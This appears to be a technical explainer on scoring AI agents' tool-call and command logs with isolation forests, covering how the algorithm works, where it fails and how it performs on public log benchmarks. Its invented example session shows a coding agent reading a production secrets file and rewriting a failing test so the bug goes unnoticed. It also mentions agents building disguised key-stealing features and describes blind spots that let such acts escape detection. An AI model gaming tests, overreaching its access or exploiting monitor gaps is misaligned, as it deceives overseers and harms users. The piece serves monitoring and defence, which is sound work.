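# Isolation forests on AI agents' tool-call and command logs: what unlabelled outlier scoring can and cannot flag

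## What is being scored, and what counts as an anomaly?

An isolation forest is an algorithm for anomaly detection, which means finding records that do not fit the pattern of the rest. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to records that are separated from the others after few splits. It needs no examples of good or bad records, so it can score the many records that AI agents produce and nobody has labelled. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and chooses each step itself. Scoring the logs for unusual events is one way for a company that runs agents to look for things they should not have done.

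Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, trace the idea to a 1987 paper in which the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed that break-ins involve abnormal use of a system and could be detected by looking for it. They argue that later researchers applied this premise to computer networks almost unchanged and seldom checked whether it held there. The premise also needs to be checked for agents.

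### The log of one session

An agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is one request to an outside program, and it consists of the tool's name, the arguments the agent passes and the response. A session is one run of an agent on one task, from first action to last (many papers call this a trajectory or trace).

Suppose that an online shop prints the wrong date on invoices issued shortly after midnight, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The log of the session might look like this:

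| Line | Time | Tool | Arguments | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:03 | read file | `invoices/dates.py` | 84 lines |
| 2 | 10:00:09 | run command | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 11 passed, 1 failed |
| 3 | 10:00:31 | edit file | `invoices/dates.py` | 2 lines changed |
| 4 | 10:00:36 | run command | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 11 passed, 1 failed |
| 5 | 10:00:52 | read file | `config/production.env` | 19 lines |
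| 6 | 10:01:04 | run command | `pip install tzdata` | installed |
| 7 | 10:01:20 | edit file | `tests/test_dates.py` | 1 line changed |
| 8 | 10:01:25 | run command | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 12 passed |

`pytest` runs the project's automated tests, `pip install` downloads a code package from a public server, and `tzdata` is a package that lists the world's time zones. The file `production.env` holds the shop's live settings, including passwords. The agent's first edit did not fix the failing test. Its second edit changed the test to expect the wrong date, so all twelve tests pass even though the bug is still there.

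Real sessions of this type are common, and their logs are usually longer than the eight lines in the invented one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 26% of them, the main purpose was to fix something broken. A typical session had about four user prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, so a real log might have forty lines.

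The command log is a second kind of record, one level below the tool calls. It records the shell commands and system events that an agent's work causes. The single call on line 6 would leave many entries there, including a new process, a connection to the package server and a long run of files written to disk. An operator can collect these events from the operating system without changing the agent's own software. An operator can also collect tool calls from outside the agent. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, collects them at a network gateway, which captures each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

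Logs often lack some of what an investigator would like to know. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs, timing and execution context, but fewer keep the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions that govern its actions. In the example, line 5 shows that the agent read the live settings, but the log doesn't show whether it was allowed to.

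### Why operators want scores without labels

A label marks a record as good or bad. With enough labelled records, an operator could train an ordinary classifier and would have little reason to score records by how unusual they are.

One obstacle is that confirmed cases are rare. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions for five months and disclosed the results in March 2026. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest severity level. That is fewer than one alert per ten thousand sessions, including the tests.

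Labelling is also slow. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAADBench*, a benchmark for finding faults in teams of agents, that someone must inspect long records to label single steps, and must start again when a new language model replaces the old one. They avoided this work by giving their agents puzzles with known answers, so that a program could mark each step, but deployed agents rarely have such tasks.

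Nobody has a list of everything an agent might do wrong. An operator can write a rule that raises an alarm whenever an agent opens `production.env`, and perhaps should. But, as Gates and Taylor say of rules that match known attacks, someone has to see a malicious act before anyone can write a rule for it. A set of labelled examples would be incomplete too. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) observe in *Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey of the field, that labelled examples of every type of bad behaviour are usually harder to gather than examples of normal behaviour, and that new types of bad behaviour keep arising.

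Unlabelled scoring avoids all this by ranking records from most to least unusual, with no record marked good or bad. An analyst reads the first few, or sets a cutoff and reads everything above it.

### Three kinds of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues divide anomalies into three kinds, and the invented log contains one of each.

A point anomaly is a single record that is odd compared with all the others. The package download on line 6 is one if the shop's agents mostly read files, edit them and run tests, and almost never install anything. Comparing the download with many other events is enough to show that it is odd.

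A contextual anomaly is odd in its setting but would be normal in another. The survey's example is a shopper who spends $1,000 in a week, which is usual for that shopper at Christmas but strange in July. In the log, the reading of `production.env` on line 5 fits this description. An agent switching the shop to a new payment provider has to open that file, but an agent repairing a date function has no evident need to. Chandola and colleagues separate attributes that describe the behaviour (here, which tool and which file) from those that fix the context (here, the task). They stress that whoever sets up the detector has to specify the context. If the task is not recorded, the two readings of the file are identical in the data.

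A collective anomaly is a group of related records that are odd together though each is ordinary alone. On line 4 a test fails, on line 7 the agent edits the test, and on line 8 the test passes. Agents routinely run tests and often have good reason to edit them. The combination is peculiar because the failing test became a passing one with no change to the shop's own code in between. The survey's example from computer security is a buffer overflow (a way of forcing a program to run an intruder's code), followed by a remote login and then a file transfer. Each event also occurs harmlessly elsewhere in the same record, but together they match a typical attack in which the intruder copies data off the machine.

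The division matters because an isolation forest in its plain form scores records one at a time, without using the links between them, and so detects point anomalies. Chandola and colleagues consider point methods inapplicable to logs of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, because intrusions there show up in which calls occur together. That is a little too strong for agents' logs, since an operator can choose what one record is, whether that is a single tool call, a stretch of ten calls or a whole session summarised as a row of numbers, such as eight calls, two edits and one download. A row that included "edits to tests between a failure and a pass" would turn the collective anomaly above into a point anomaly. But somebody has to think of that number beforehand, which brings back part of the problem that unlabelled scoring was meant to avoid.

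Some organisations that hold this data can only score individual calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API through which customers run their own agents. The company could not reliably join those calls into sessions, so it analysed each one in isolation. Scoring calls this way could flag the unusual download but would miss the altered test, which would look like any other edit.

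### Rare, different, mistaken, harmful

In writing about AI agents, "anomaly" refers to at least four different properties, and a detector that finds one may not find the others.

A record is rare if few others like it occur, and different in form if its measurable features lie far from those of typical records. The two usually go together, and *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) treats them as the common core of the field, while noting that what counts as an anomaly varies fundamentally between applications. But a record can differ in form without being rare. Gates and Taylor argue that deviations from expected behaviour may be frequent, citing a sudden jump in the rate of ordinary network traffic. Similarly, if a faulty update led every agent in a company to reinstall the same package on the same morning, the logs would contain hundreds of installs that differ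 from normal work.

In much of the recent work on agents, an anomaly is a mistaken action, meaning one that fails or does not advance the task. *TrajAD* (2026) includes made-up tool parameters, endless loops and redundant steps that each look plausible on their own. Ma and colleagues count an action as anomalous when its result is wrong. By that definition, 19.68% of the 17,180 actions in their evaluation set were anomalies, so they were not rare. Mistakes do not always matter, either. Depending on the language model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failures occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve. The first edit in the invented log, on line 3, is a mild mistake of this kind, since it achieved nothing but did no damage.

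A harmful action damages the user or somebody else. Operators care about harm more than any other property, but it is also the furthest from anything a program can measure in a log, partly because it depends on local rules. Gates and Taylor remark that peer-to-peer file sharing may count as malicious on a military network and as normal at a university. Likewise, whether an agent did wrong by reading `production.env` depends on what the organisation permits.

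Scoring each event by its form alone would rank the package download on line 6 well above the edit on line 7, although only the edit is harmful. The download stands out because it is the session's only installation, but it just fetched a standard list of time zones. The edit is a one-line change to a file, which is very common in a coding agent's log. It disabled the check that would have caught the bug, so customers still receive invoices with the wrong date.

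The same mismatch appears in real traffic. Only 0.8% of the calls that Anthropic sampled, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and most such emails are harmless. In one of the groups of calls that Anthropic rated riskiest on average, agents built hidden means of stealing access keys and disguised them as ordinary program features. Anthropic believes that many of these cases were tests rather than real thefts. Still, writing a disguised feature takes file edits and commands, and software engineering made up nearly half of all the calls.

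### How much labelling a detector needs

A supervised detector learns to tell good records from bad ones using labelled examples of both. It tends to do well on the types of bad record it was trained on, but operators mostly lack the examples it needs.

One-class training uses only records known to be good, so the detector learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. This is easier to arrange, but it still requires some labelling because someone has to confirm that the training records are good. Gates and Taylor doubt that such clean data is easy to obtain. If the training set contains an unnoticed attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. They describe one team that built its clean set by keeping only network traffic patterns that recurred on three different days, which assumes that attacks don't recur.

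Unlabelled scoring uses unfiltered records, including any bad ones. Chandola and colleagues point out that it assumes normal records far outnumber anomalies, and that it raises many false alarms when this assumption is false.

Studies use the term "semisupervised" differently. Chandola and colleagues use it for one-class training, whereas Ma and colleagues reserve it for detectors that receive labels for 5% of the anomalies. An isolation forest can run on a raw log or on sessions that somebody has already cleared, and a good result from cleared sessions does not show how the forest would do on a raw log.

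### How to measure a detector

Researchers need labels to test a detector, even one that doesn't use them, because they have to check its ranking against which sessions were actually bad. For example, an operator might have 1,000 sessions, 10 of them bad, and flag the 50 with the highest scores.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good sessions | 42 | 948 | 990 |
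| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all records that are truly bad, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of bad records that the detector catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 8 of 50, or 16%. The false positive rate is the share of good records wrongly flagged, 42 of 990, or about 4.2%. The same 50 alarms therefore produce a false positive rate that sounds low and a precision that sounds poor. Gates and Taylor complain that academic researchers are unusually tolerant of false alarms, and quote one team that described its false alarm rate as "only 4.6%".

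Recall, precision and the false positive rate change when the operator moves the cutoff, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, because it measures the whole ranking. It is the chance that a random bad record has a higher score than a random good one. The example contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one bad and one good session. If the bad session had the higher score in 9,405 of those pairs, the AUROC would be 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

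AUROC does not depend on the base rate either. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 sessions were bad, about the proportion in Ma and colleagues' data, instead of 10. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would rise from 16% to about 82%. A detector can therefore have the same AUROC on a benchmark with many anomalies, where most of its alerts are correct, and in real use, where anomalies are rare and most of its alerts are false.

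In Ma and colleagues' tests, the best detectors did better with labels than without. The best detector without labels was a reviewing model, a language model asked to read the records and judge them, which reached an AUROC of 0.60. The best one-class detector reached 0.70, the best with 5% of the anomalies labelled reached 0.80, and the best with full labels reached 0.88. All four figures measure how well the detectors found wrong steps in puzzles. The puzzles contained no examples of harm, so the figures don't measure how well the same detectors would find it.

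## How does an isolation forest score events without labels?

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. Most earlier detectors built a description of normal data and then looked for records that did not fit it. *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, their longer account of the method, shows that a detector can work without measuring distance or density, because a record that is unlike the rest is easy to separate from the others.

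The forest works on a table of numbers, with one row per record and one column per feature. For agents, a row might be a session, with columns for running time, number of file edits and number of outbound requests (messages the session's programs send to servers outside the company). The table has no column labelling sessions as good or bad.

### Growing the trees

The algorithm builds each tree as follows.

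1. Draw a random sample of records from the log, usually 256.
2. Pick one feature at random from those whose values still differ within the sample.
3. Pick a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the sample. Every point in the range is equally likely.
4. Put the records at or below the split value in one group and the rest in another.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 inside each group, until a group holds a single record or the tree reaches a depth limit.

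It then draws a fresh sample and grows another tree, typically until there are about 100. These numbers are the defaults in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, according to Debian's packaged copy of its code, *_iforest.py*. An isolation forest chooses the feature and threshold for each split at random. Despite its similar name, a random forest uses labels to choose the feature and threshold that best sort its examples into classes, as Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*.

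To score a record, the algorithm sends it down every tree and counts the splits it passes in each one, which is its path length. A record far from the others tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a record with many close neighbours.

The depth limit is the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, rounded up, which is 8 for 256 records. Stopping there saves computation, since only short paths matter for finding anomalies. Many ordinary records are still grouped with others when the tree stops. For these records, the algorithm adds the average number of further splits that a group of that size would need (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018, *Extended Isolation Forest*). A record that reaches depth 8 in a group of 20 gets a path length of about 13.2, because separating 20 records takes 5.2 more splits on average.

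### From path length to score

A path length of 5 would be short in a tree of 256 records and long in a tree of six. The score therefore compares a record's average path length with the average for a sample of that size:

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n))

Here h is the record's path length in one tree, E[h] is its average over all the trees, and n is the number of records in each tree's sample. The term c(n) is the typical path length for n records:

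c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

H(i) is the i-th harmonic number, so H(5) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. For large i, H(i) is close to the natural logarithm of i plus 0.577. The formula for c(n) comes from binary search trees, which store sorted data and have the same shape as isolation trees. It gives the average length of an unsuccessful search in such a tree. For the usual sample of 256 records, c(n) is about 10.2.

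A record whose average path length equals c(n) scores exactly 0.5. The score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter and 0 as it gets longer. The score is not a probability, so 0.77 does not mean a 77% chance that the session is bad, or even anomalous.

### A worked example

Suppose six sessions made 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 50 outbound requests, and the request count is the only feature. The first split falls at a random point between 1 and 50. The gap between 5 and 50 covers 45 of those 49 units, so the split has a 92% chance of landing there and separating the session with 50 requests from the rest.

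Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived an exact formula for the expected path length with one feature. If the values in increasing order are x₁ to xₙ, the expected path length of xᵢ is the sum of two parts:

- for each j from 2 to i, (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) / (xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁)
- for each j from i + 1 to n, (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) / (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Each fraction belongs to one gap between neighbouring values. It is the gap's width divided by the distance from the gap's far end to the record, and it equals the chance that the record's path includes a split in that gap.

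The session with 3 requests is alone only after splits land in the gaps on both sides of it, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, so these gaps contribute 1 each. The gap from 1 to 2 counts only if a split lands there before one lands between 2 and 3. The two gaps are equally wide, so the gap from 1 to 2 contributes 1/2, as does the gap from 4 to 5 for the same reason. The gap from 5 to 50 contributes 45/47. The total is 3.96 splits on average.

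For the session with 50 requests, the gap next to it contributes 1. The other gaps contribute 1/46, 1/47, 1/48 and 1/49, because a split is very unlikely to land in any of them first. The total is 1.08. The scores below use c(6) = 2.9.

| Outbound requests | Expected path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3.96 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 3.81 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 0.48 |
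| 50 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

Zheng and colleagues derived the formula by treating the growth of a tree as a random walk, a process in which each step is random and depends only on the current position. They track the two ends, the smallest and largest values, of whichever group still contains the record. For the session with 3 requests, the ends start at 1 and 50. If the first split falls at 4.6, the sessions with 5 and 50 requests drop out and the ends become 1 and 4. If the next falls at 1.3, they become 2 and 4. The walk stops when both ends reach 3. The chance of each move depends only on the current ends and the widths of the gaps between them. They then prove that the steps from below and from above can be counted separately, and that adding one more value beyond either end raises the expected count by exactly one of the fractions above.

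The formula also shows how much a score depends on the other records. If the last session had made 6 requests instead of 50, the six values would be evenly spaced and their average path length would be exactly 2.9. The sessions with 1 and 6 requests would score 0.58, and those with 3 and 4 would score 0.45. Values at the edge of the range get higher scores even when nothing is wrong, because they have neighbours on only one side. A value in the middle needs at least two splits however isolated it is, which makes unusual records between two groups of normal ones harder to find.

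Only the relative widths of the gaps matter, so measuring time in seconds or milliseconds gives the same scores. Taking logarithms changes the scores because it shrinks the gaps between large values. If the operator stored the logarithm of the number of requests, the score of the session with 50 requests would fall from 0.77 to 0.70, and that of the session with 1 request would rise from 0.49 to 0.58.

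The calculation leaves out the depth limit, which according to Zheng and colleagues does not change the order of the records. Using only one feature is a bigger simplification. In a test with four points and two features, they found that adding the two sides separately gave an expected path length of 744/288 for one point, instead of the true 745/288. The error is tiny here, but it proves that the formula does not extend to several features, and they suspect that no general formula exists for that case.

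### Why each tree uses a small sample

Each tree's sample of 256 records is small for a log that may hold millions, partly to limit computation. Growing a tree takes the same amount of work however long the log is, and scoring a record with 100 trees takes at most 800 comparisons, so the total time grows only in proportion to the number of records.

Small samples can also improve the ranking. When many ordinary records lie close to an anomaly, a tree needs more splits to separate it, a problem called swamping. Sampling removes most of those neighbours and leaves a wider gap around the anomaly. Liu and colleagues find that it also reduces masking, in which similar anomalies make one another harder to isolate. If 500 of 100,000 sessions were similar anomalies with about 50 requests each, a sample of 256 would contain only one or two of them on average.

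A single tree is unreliable because an unlucky first split can isolate an ordinary record. The average over many trees is much steadier. Zheng and colleagues compared averages from real forests with their exact formula, using three artificial datasets and single features from three real ones, and the error fell quickly as they raised the number of trees from 100 to 1,000. They also proved a limit on the error, but with the usual settings of 256 records and 100 trees, it does not guarantee that the average is within even one split of the true value. The case for using 100 trees is therefore mainly experimental. Hariri and colleagues also found that scores settled after relatively few trees, in data with two, three and four features.

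### Values outside the sampled range

Every split value lies between the smallest and largest values in a tree's sample. If a later session made 5,000 requests, it would fall on the same side of every split as the session with 50, so it would get the same path length of 1.08 and the same score of 0.77. Zheng and colleagues prove that with one feature, any value outside the sample's range gets the same path length as the nearest end of that range.

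They also prove that path length changes linearly across a gap between values. A session with 20 requests is a third of the way from 5 to 50, so its path length is a third of the way from 3.08 to 1.08, or 2.42, which gives a score of 0.56. The forest can therefore score new values within the range of those it was built on. In an example from the scikit-learn documentation, a forest built on the values −1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 100 marks a new value of 90 as an outlier and new values of 0 and 0.1 as normal.

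The ceiling is most harmful when the training data has no extreme values. If the forest were trained only on the sessions that made 1 to 5 requests, a request count of 5 would score 0.57, and so would 5,000. One-class training carries this risk because removing suspicious sessions tends to remove the extreme values too.

The same thing can happen on an unfiltered log, because a small sample usually omits any particular record. Suppose a log holds 100,000 sessions, and all of them made between 1 and 5 requests except one, which made 5,000. If each tree samples 256 sessions, the chance that a given tree's sample includes the exceptional session is 256 in 100,000. With 100 trees, there is a 77% chance that every sample omits it, and then it gets the same score as a session with 5 requests. In a log of 10,000 sessions, that chance falls to about 7%.

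Real logs are usually easier to score than this example. If some sessions made 20, 30 or 80 requests, many samples would include a few of them, and the session with 5,000 would share their short paths. Other features help too, since a record with extreme values in several features tends to have a shorter path than a record with an extreme value in only one. Larger samples would also help, though they would also increase swamping. But if an operator is mainly worried about very large numbers of requests, a fixed limit is a more dependable alarm than an isolation forest.

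### What one-feature splits distort

Each split tests a single feature, so on a chart of two features, every split is a horizontal or vertical line. Researchers call these splits axis-parallel.

Hariri and colleagues mapped these scores across such charts. Their simplest dataset is a round cloud of points centred on (0, 0). The score should rise evenly with distance from the centre, but the map has bands of low scores that stretch out from the cloud horizontally and vertically. A point near (4, 0) passes through many more splits than one near (3, 3), although both are about equally far out. Most points have a vertical coordinate close to 0, so many of the horizontal cuts fall there and extend into the empty space on either side of the cloud.

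With two clouds, centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands cross. The forest then gives low scores to the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), which Hariri and colleagues call "ghost" clusters.

An agent's log could contain the same pattern. Suppose the two features are the number of private files read and the number of messages sent outside the company. Some sessions read about ten private files and send nothing, and others read none and send about ten messages. A session that reads ten private files and sends ten messages would land in the ghost cluster at (10, 10). It might be leaking data, but it could get a low score because each number is common by itself.

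### Forests with other kinds of split

The extended isolation forest, which Hariri and colleagues proposed as the remedy, cuts at random angles. At each step it picks a random point p within the range of the data and a list n of random weights, one for each feature. A record x goes to one side if (x − p) · n ≤ 0 and to the other otherwise. Each split therefore compares a weighted sum, such as 0.8 times the files read plus 1.3 times the messages sent, with a threshold. The session at (10, 10) has a larger sum than either normal group, so a single cut can separate it. Setting every weight but one to zero gives the standard forest.

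Hariri and colleagues built both kinds of forest on 2,000 points from each artificial dataset and then added 200 anomalies. The AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.999 for the single cloud and from 0.869 to 0.999 for the two clouds. For the two clouds, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all cutoffs, rose even more, from 0.303 to 0.997. At many cutoffs, most of the standard forest's alarms on the two clouds would have been false, even though its AUROC of 0.869 seemed fairly good.

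These datasets were designed to expose the flaw, and the gains on real data were smaller. AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite images, but only from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammography data. Slanted cuts also make the choice of units matter again. If the running time is in milliseconds and the number of edits is below ten, the running time will dominate almost every weighted sum, so the operator has to rescale the features first. Hariri and colleagues expect the standard forest to do best when one feature has a far wider range than the others.

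*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) makes this dependence on direction adjustable. Making some angles more likely than others can make the forest more sensitive to unusual values of a chosen feature, so an operator could give outbound requests more influence than running time. Like the choice of features, this weighting relies on someone's judgement about what misbehaviour would look like.

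Some anomalies are hard to separate with any straight cut. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a few odd points surrounded by a ring of normal ones. Its method passes each record through untrained neural networks with random weights. Each network turns the record into a new list of numbers that mix the original features in a complicated way, so ordinary one-feature splits on these numbers correspond to curved cuts through the original data. Only some of the networks will expose a given anomaly, but short paths in their trees are enough to raise its average score. The standard setting is 50 networks with six trees each.

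Deep Isolation Forest also multiplies the usual score by the average distance between the record's values and the split values on its path, because a record far from its split values probably lies in a sparse area. The added factor could help with values outside the sampled range too, since the distance can keep growing after the path length has stopped changing.

On ten real datasets, Xu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.925 for their deep forest, 0.888 for the extended forest and 0.836 for the standard one. The extended forest ran out of memory on one dataset with 139,352 features, so its average covers only the other nine. The differences were large for attacks on computer networks. On data with hidden backdoors, for example, the deep forest scored 0.918 and the standard forest 0.731. On credit card fraud, however, they scored 0.953 and 0.950. The average area under the precision–recall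 curve was only 0.351 for the deep forest and 0.144 for the standard one, so all of these methods would raise many false alarms.

A method called iNNE uses spheres instead of trees. As Cao and colleagues describe it, iNNE draws a sphere around each record in a small sample, extending to that record's nearest neighbour. Records in sparse areas get large spheres and high scores, and a new record outside every sphere gets the maximum score of 1. With a sample of sessions that made 1 to 5 requests, iNNE would give a session with 5 requests a score of 0 and one with 5,000 a score of 1, whereas the standard forest gives both 0.57. However, the operator has to choose a distance measure, and Xu and colleagues warn that results depend on that choice.

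Changing only the scoring rule can matter as much as changing the splits. *Isolation forests* (2021) compares seven rules for the extended forest, some based on path length and others on how densely records fill the regions that the splits create. On the Waveform-1 dataset, the AUROC was 0.762 with path length and 0.852 with median density. On a thyroid disease dataset, path length did slightly better, with 0.956 against 0.944. An operator would need labelled sessions to test directly which rule works best on their logs.

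### Few and different

All these methods rely on the assumption that anomalies are "few and different", as Liu and colleagues put it. The algorithm uses no other criterion. The harmful edit in the invoice session doesn't fit that description, although the harmless download does.

When anomalies are numerous, they fill the gaps that would otherwise make them easy to separate. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the share of anomalies in the training data from 0% to 10%. As the share rose, AUROC generally fell for every kind of detector, though by different amounts on different datasets.

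How far a record must be from the normal data to be sure of the shortest expected path depends on how unevenly the normal data is spaced. Zheng and colleagues worked out this distance for a single outlier at the edge of one feature. Let U be the widest gap between neighbouring normal values and κ the ratio of the widest gap to the narrowest. Under a condition that nearly all the real features they checked satisfy, the outlier is certain to have the shortest expected path if it is more than U × κ from the nearest normal value. If the gaps between normal sessions range from 1 to 10 requests, U and κ are both 10, so the outlier must be more than 100 requests away for this guarantee to hold. Between 10 and 100 requests away, it may still rank first, but for some arrangements of the normal values another session will have an equally short or shorter path.

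A simpler detector, which scores each record by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, needs a gap of only 28 requests in the same example if k is 5. But the required gap grows with k, and a small k can miss anomalies that are close together. The isolation forest needs a larger gap but has no comparable setting to tune. This is an advantage on unlabelled logs, where an operator has no known anomalies to help choose k.

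## How well does it work on ordinary computer logs?

The network data in Xu and colleagues' tests came as tables of numbers, but software logs come as text, so someone has to convert the lines into rows of numbers before an isolation forest can score them. That conversion affects the results about as much as the choice of detector does.

### From lines of text to rows of counts

*Experience Report* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual procedure, which starts by parsing each line to separate the constant part from the part that varies. If two lines report closed connections from different network addresses, the parser assigns both to one event type, "Connection from * closed". The constant parts come from the program's code, so a log of millions of lines may contain only a few dozen event types.

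Parsing discards the variable part, which can matter. In the invoice session, reading `invoices/dates.py` and reading `config/production.env` would both become "read file *", and the row would not show that the agent had opened the live settings.

The next step groups the lines into windows. A session window collects all lines that share an identifier, such as a user's session ID. If the log has no identifier, a fixed window collects all lines from one period, such as an hour. A sliding window also covers a set period, but overlaps with its neighbours. If an hour-long window advances five minutes at a time, each line falls into twelve windows.

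The last step counts how often each event type occurs in each group. With seven event types, the row [0, 0, 2, 3, 0, 1, 0] means that the third type occurred twice, the fourth three times and the sixth once.

### What counting does to the order of events

Suppose a program updates a settings file by reading the old contents and then writing new ones. A normal run produces six events, and two faulty runs produce the same events in a different order.

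| Run | Events in order |
|---|---|
| Normal | open, read, close, open, write, close |
| Reversed | open, write, close, open, read, close |
| Broken | open, read, close, write, open, close |

The reversed run overwrites the old settings before reading them. The broken run tries to write when no file is open. All three runs contain two opens, one read, one write and two closes, so an isolation forest built only on these counts gives them the same score.

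Counting pairs of adjacent events restores some of the order:

| Pair | Normal | Reversed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, read | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| read, close | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| close, open | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| open, write | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| write, close | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| close, write | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| write, open | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| open, close | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The broken run now differs from the normal run in six columns, but the reversed run still has the same counts as the normal one. Counting sequences of three events would distinguish those two, because "read, close, open" occurs only in the normal run. However, this could require many more columns, since 33 event types allow 1,089 possible pairs and 35,937 possible sequences of three. Even if most never occur, the forest picks its columns at random, so it will less often pick the few that reveal a fault.

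### Short sequences of system calls

The practice of checking short sequences goes back to Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They recorded the system calls of sendmail, a program that delivers email. For each call, they noted which calls followed it and how many places later, up to a fixed distance. They stored these relations in a database to represent normal behaviour. To test a new run, they counted how many of its relations were missing from the database.

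This method catches the reversed run. The database, built from the normal run with a lookahead of up to three places, has no open two places after a write, no read three places after a write, and no read two places after a close. The reversed run has all three, so it has 3 mismatches out of a possible 12.

Forrest and colleagues built their database of normal behaviour from 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible. The messages generated over 1.5 million system calls, but the database for sequences of six calls contained only about 1,500 entries. The researchers estimated that these entries covered 0.00005% of all possible patterns. The method detected several common break-ins that exploited sendmail and lpr, a printing program.

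Their detector used a form of one-class training, since they made the normal messages themselves. It also treats novelty differently from a forest. It counts a relation missing from the database as a mismatch. In a forest, a pair that never occurs in the training data has a column of zeros, so no tree splits on it. A new session that contains the pair therefore gets the same score as an otherwise identical session without it.

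### Results on HDFS and BGL

Two public datasets dominate research on software logs. HDFS comes from a file system that stores data in blocks across many machines, and each session contains the log lines for one block. BGL comes from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer and has a label on every line. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 575,061 sessions in HDFS, of which 2.9% are anomalous. HDFS has 29 event types, and its sessions average 19 lines. BGL has 2,746 event types, and when its log is split into windows of 100 lines, about 10% of them are anomalous.

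A 2016 study by He and colleagues tested six methods on two production datasets, none of them an isolation forest. Their toolkit, loglizer, now includes one, and Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software, lists the toolkit's results on the HDFS dataset. The forest reached a precision of 0.830 and a recall of 0.776. Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.802.

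That score put the isolation forest in the middle of the methods that learn without labelled anomalies. Invariants mining, which looks for relations that normally hold between counts, such as equal numbers of opened and closed files, scored 0.915. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, scored 0.363 because it missed 78% of the anomalies. A decision tree trained on labels scored 0.998.

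Other tests of isolation forests were less favourable. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the method scored 0.61 on HDFS and 0.70 on BGL, even with training data free of anomalies. In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021), it was generally the worst of five unsupervised methods on three supercomputer logs, and its results depended heavily on where the researchers split the log into training and test data.

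In the broadest test, Nyyssölä and colleagues combined seven datasets, four detectors, three text representations and eight ways of preparing the data, and repeated each of the 672 combinations five times. The text representations were whole words, three-character fragments and parsed event types, which appear as "terms" in the table.

| Detector | What raises a record's score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
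| Out-of-vocabulary detector | terms absent from the training data | 0.662 |
| k-means | distance from the nearest cluster centre | 0.649 |
| Rarity model | terms that are rare in the training data | 0.598 |
| Isolation forest | short paths | 0.573 |

The forest was the weakest and slowest of the detectors. On one large log split into three-character fragments, it took over three and a half minutes to train and score, compared with about ten seconds for k-means. The researchers did not tune any of the detectors, so the forest could probably do better, though an operator without labels could not easily tune it.

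The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of detector. Averaged over all four detectors, AUROC ranged from 0.845 on HDFS to 0.466 on Spirit, another supercomputer log. Two-thirds of the lines in Spirit are labelled as anomalies, and detectors trained on the unfiltered log mostly ranked them as less anomalous than the normal lines. Across all the datasets, removing anomalies from the training data raised the mean AUROC from 0.538 to 0.702.

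F1 scores can hide such failures. The highest mean F1 in the study, 0.884, was on the small Hadoop dataset, where the mean AUROC was only 0.645. Of the dataset's 54 sequences, 43 are anomalous, so flagging every sequence would give an F1 of 0.89.

### How hard are these datasets?

Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, examined six public log datasets, including HDFS and BGL. They concluded that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events, and that simple techniques are enough to detect them.

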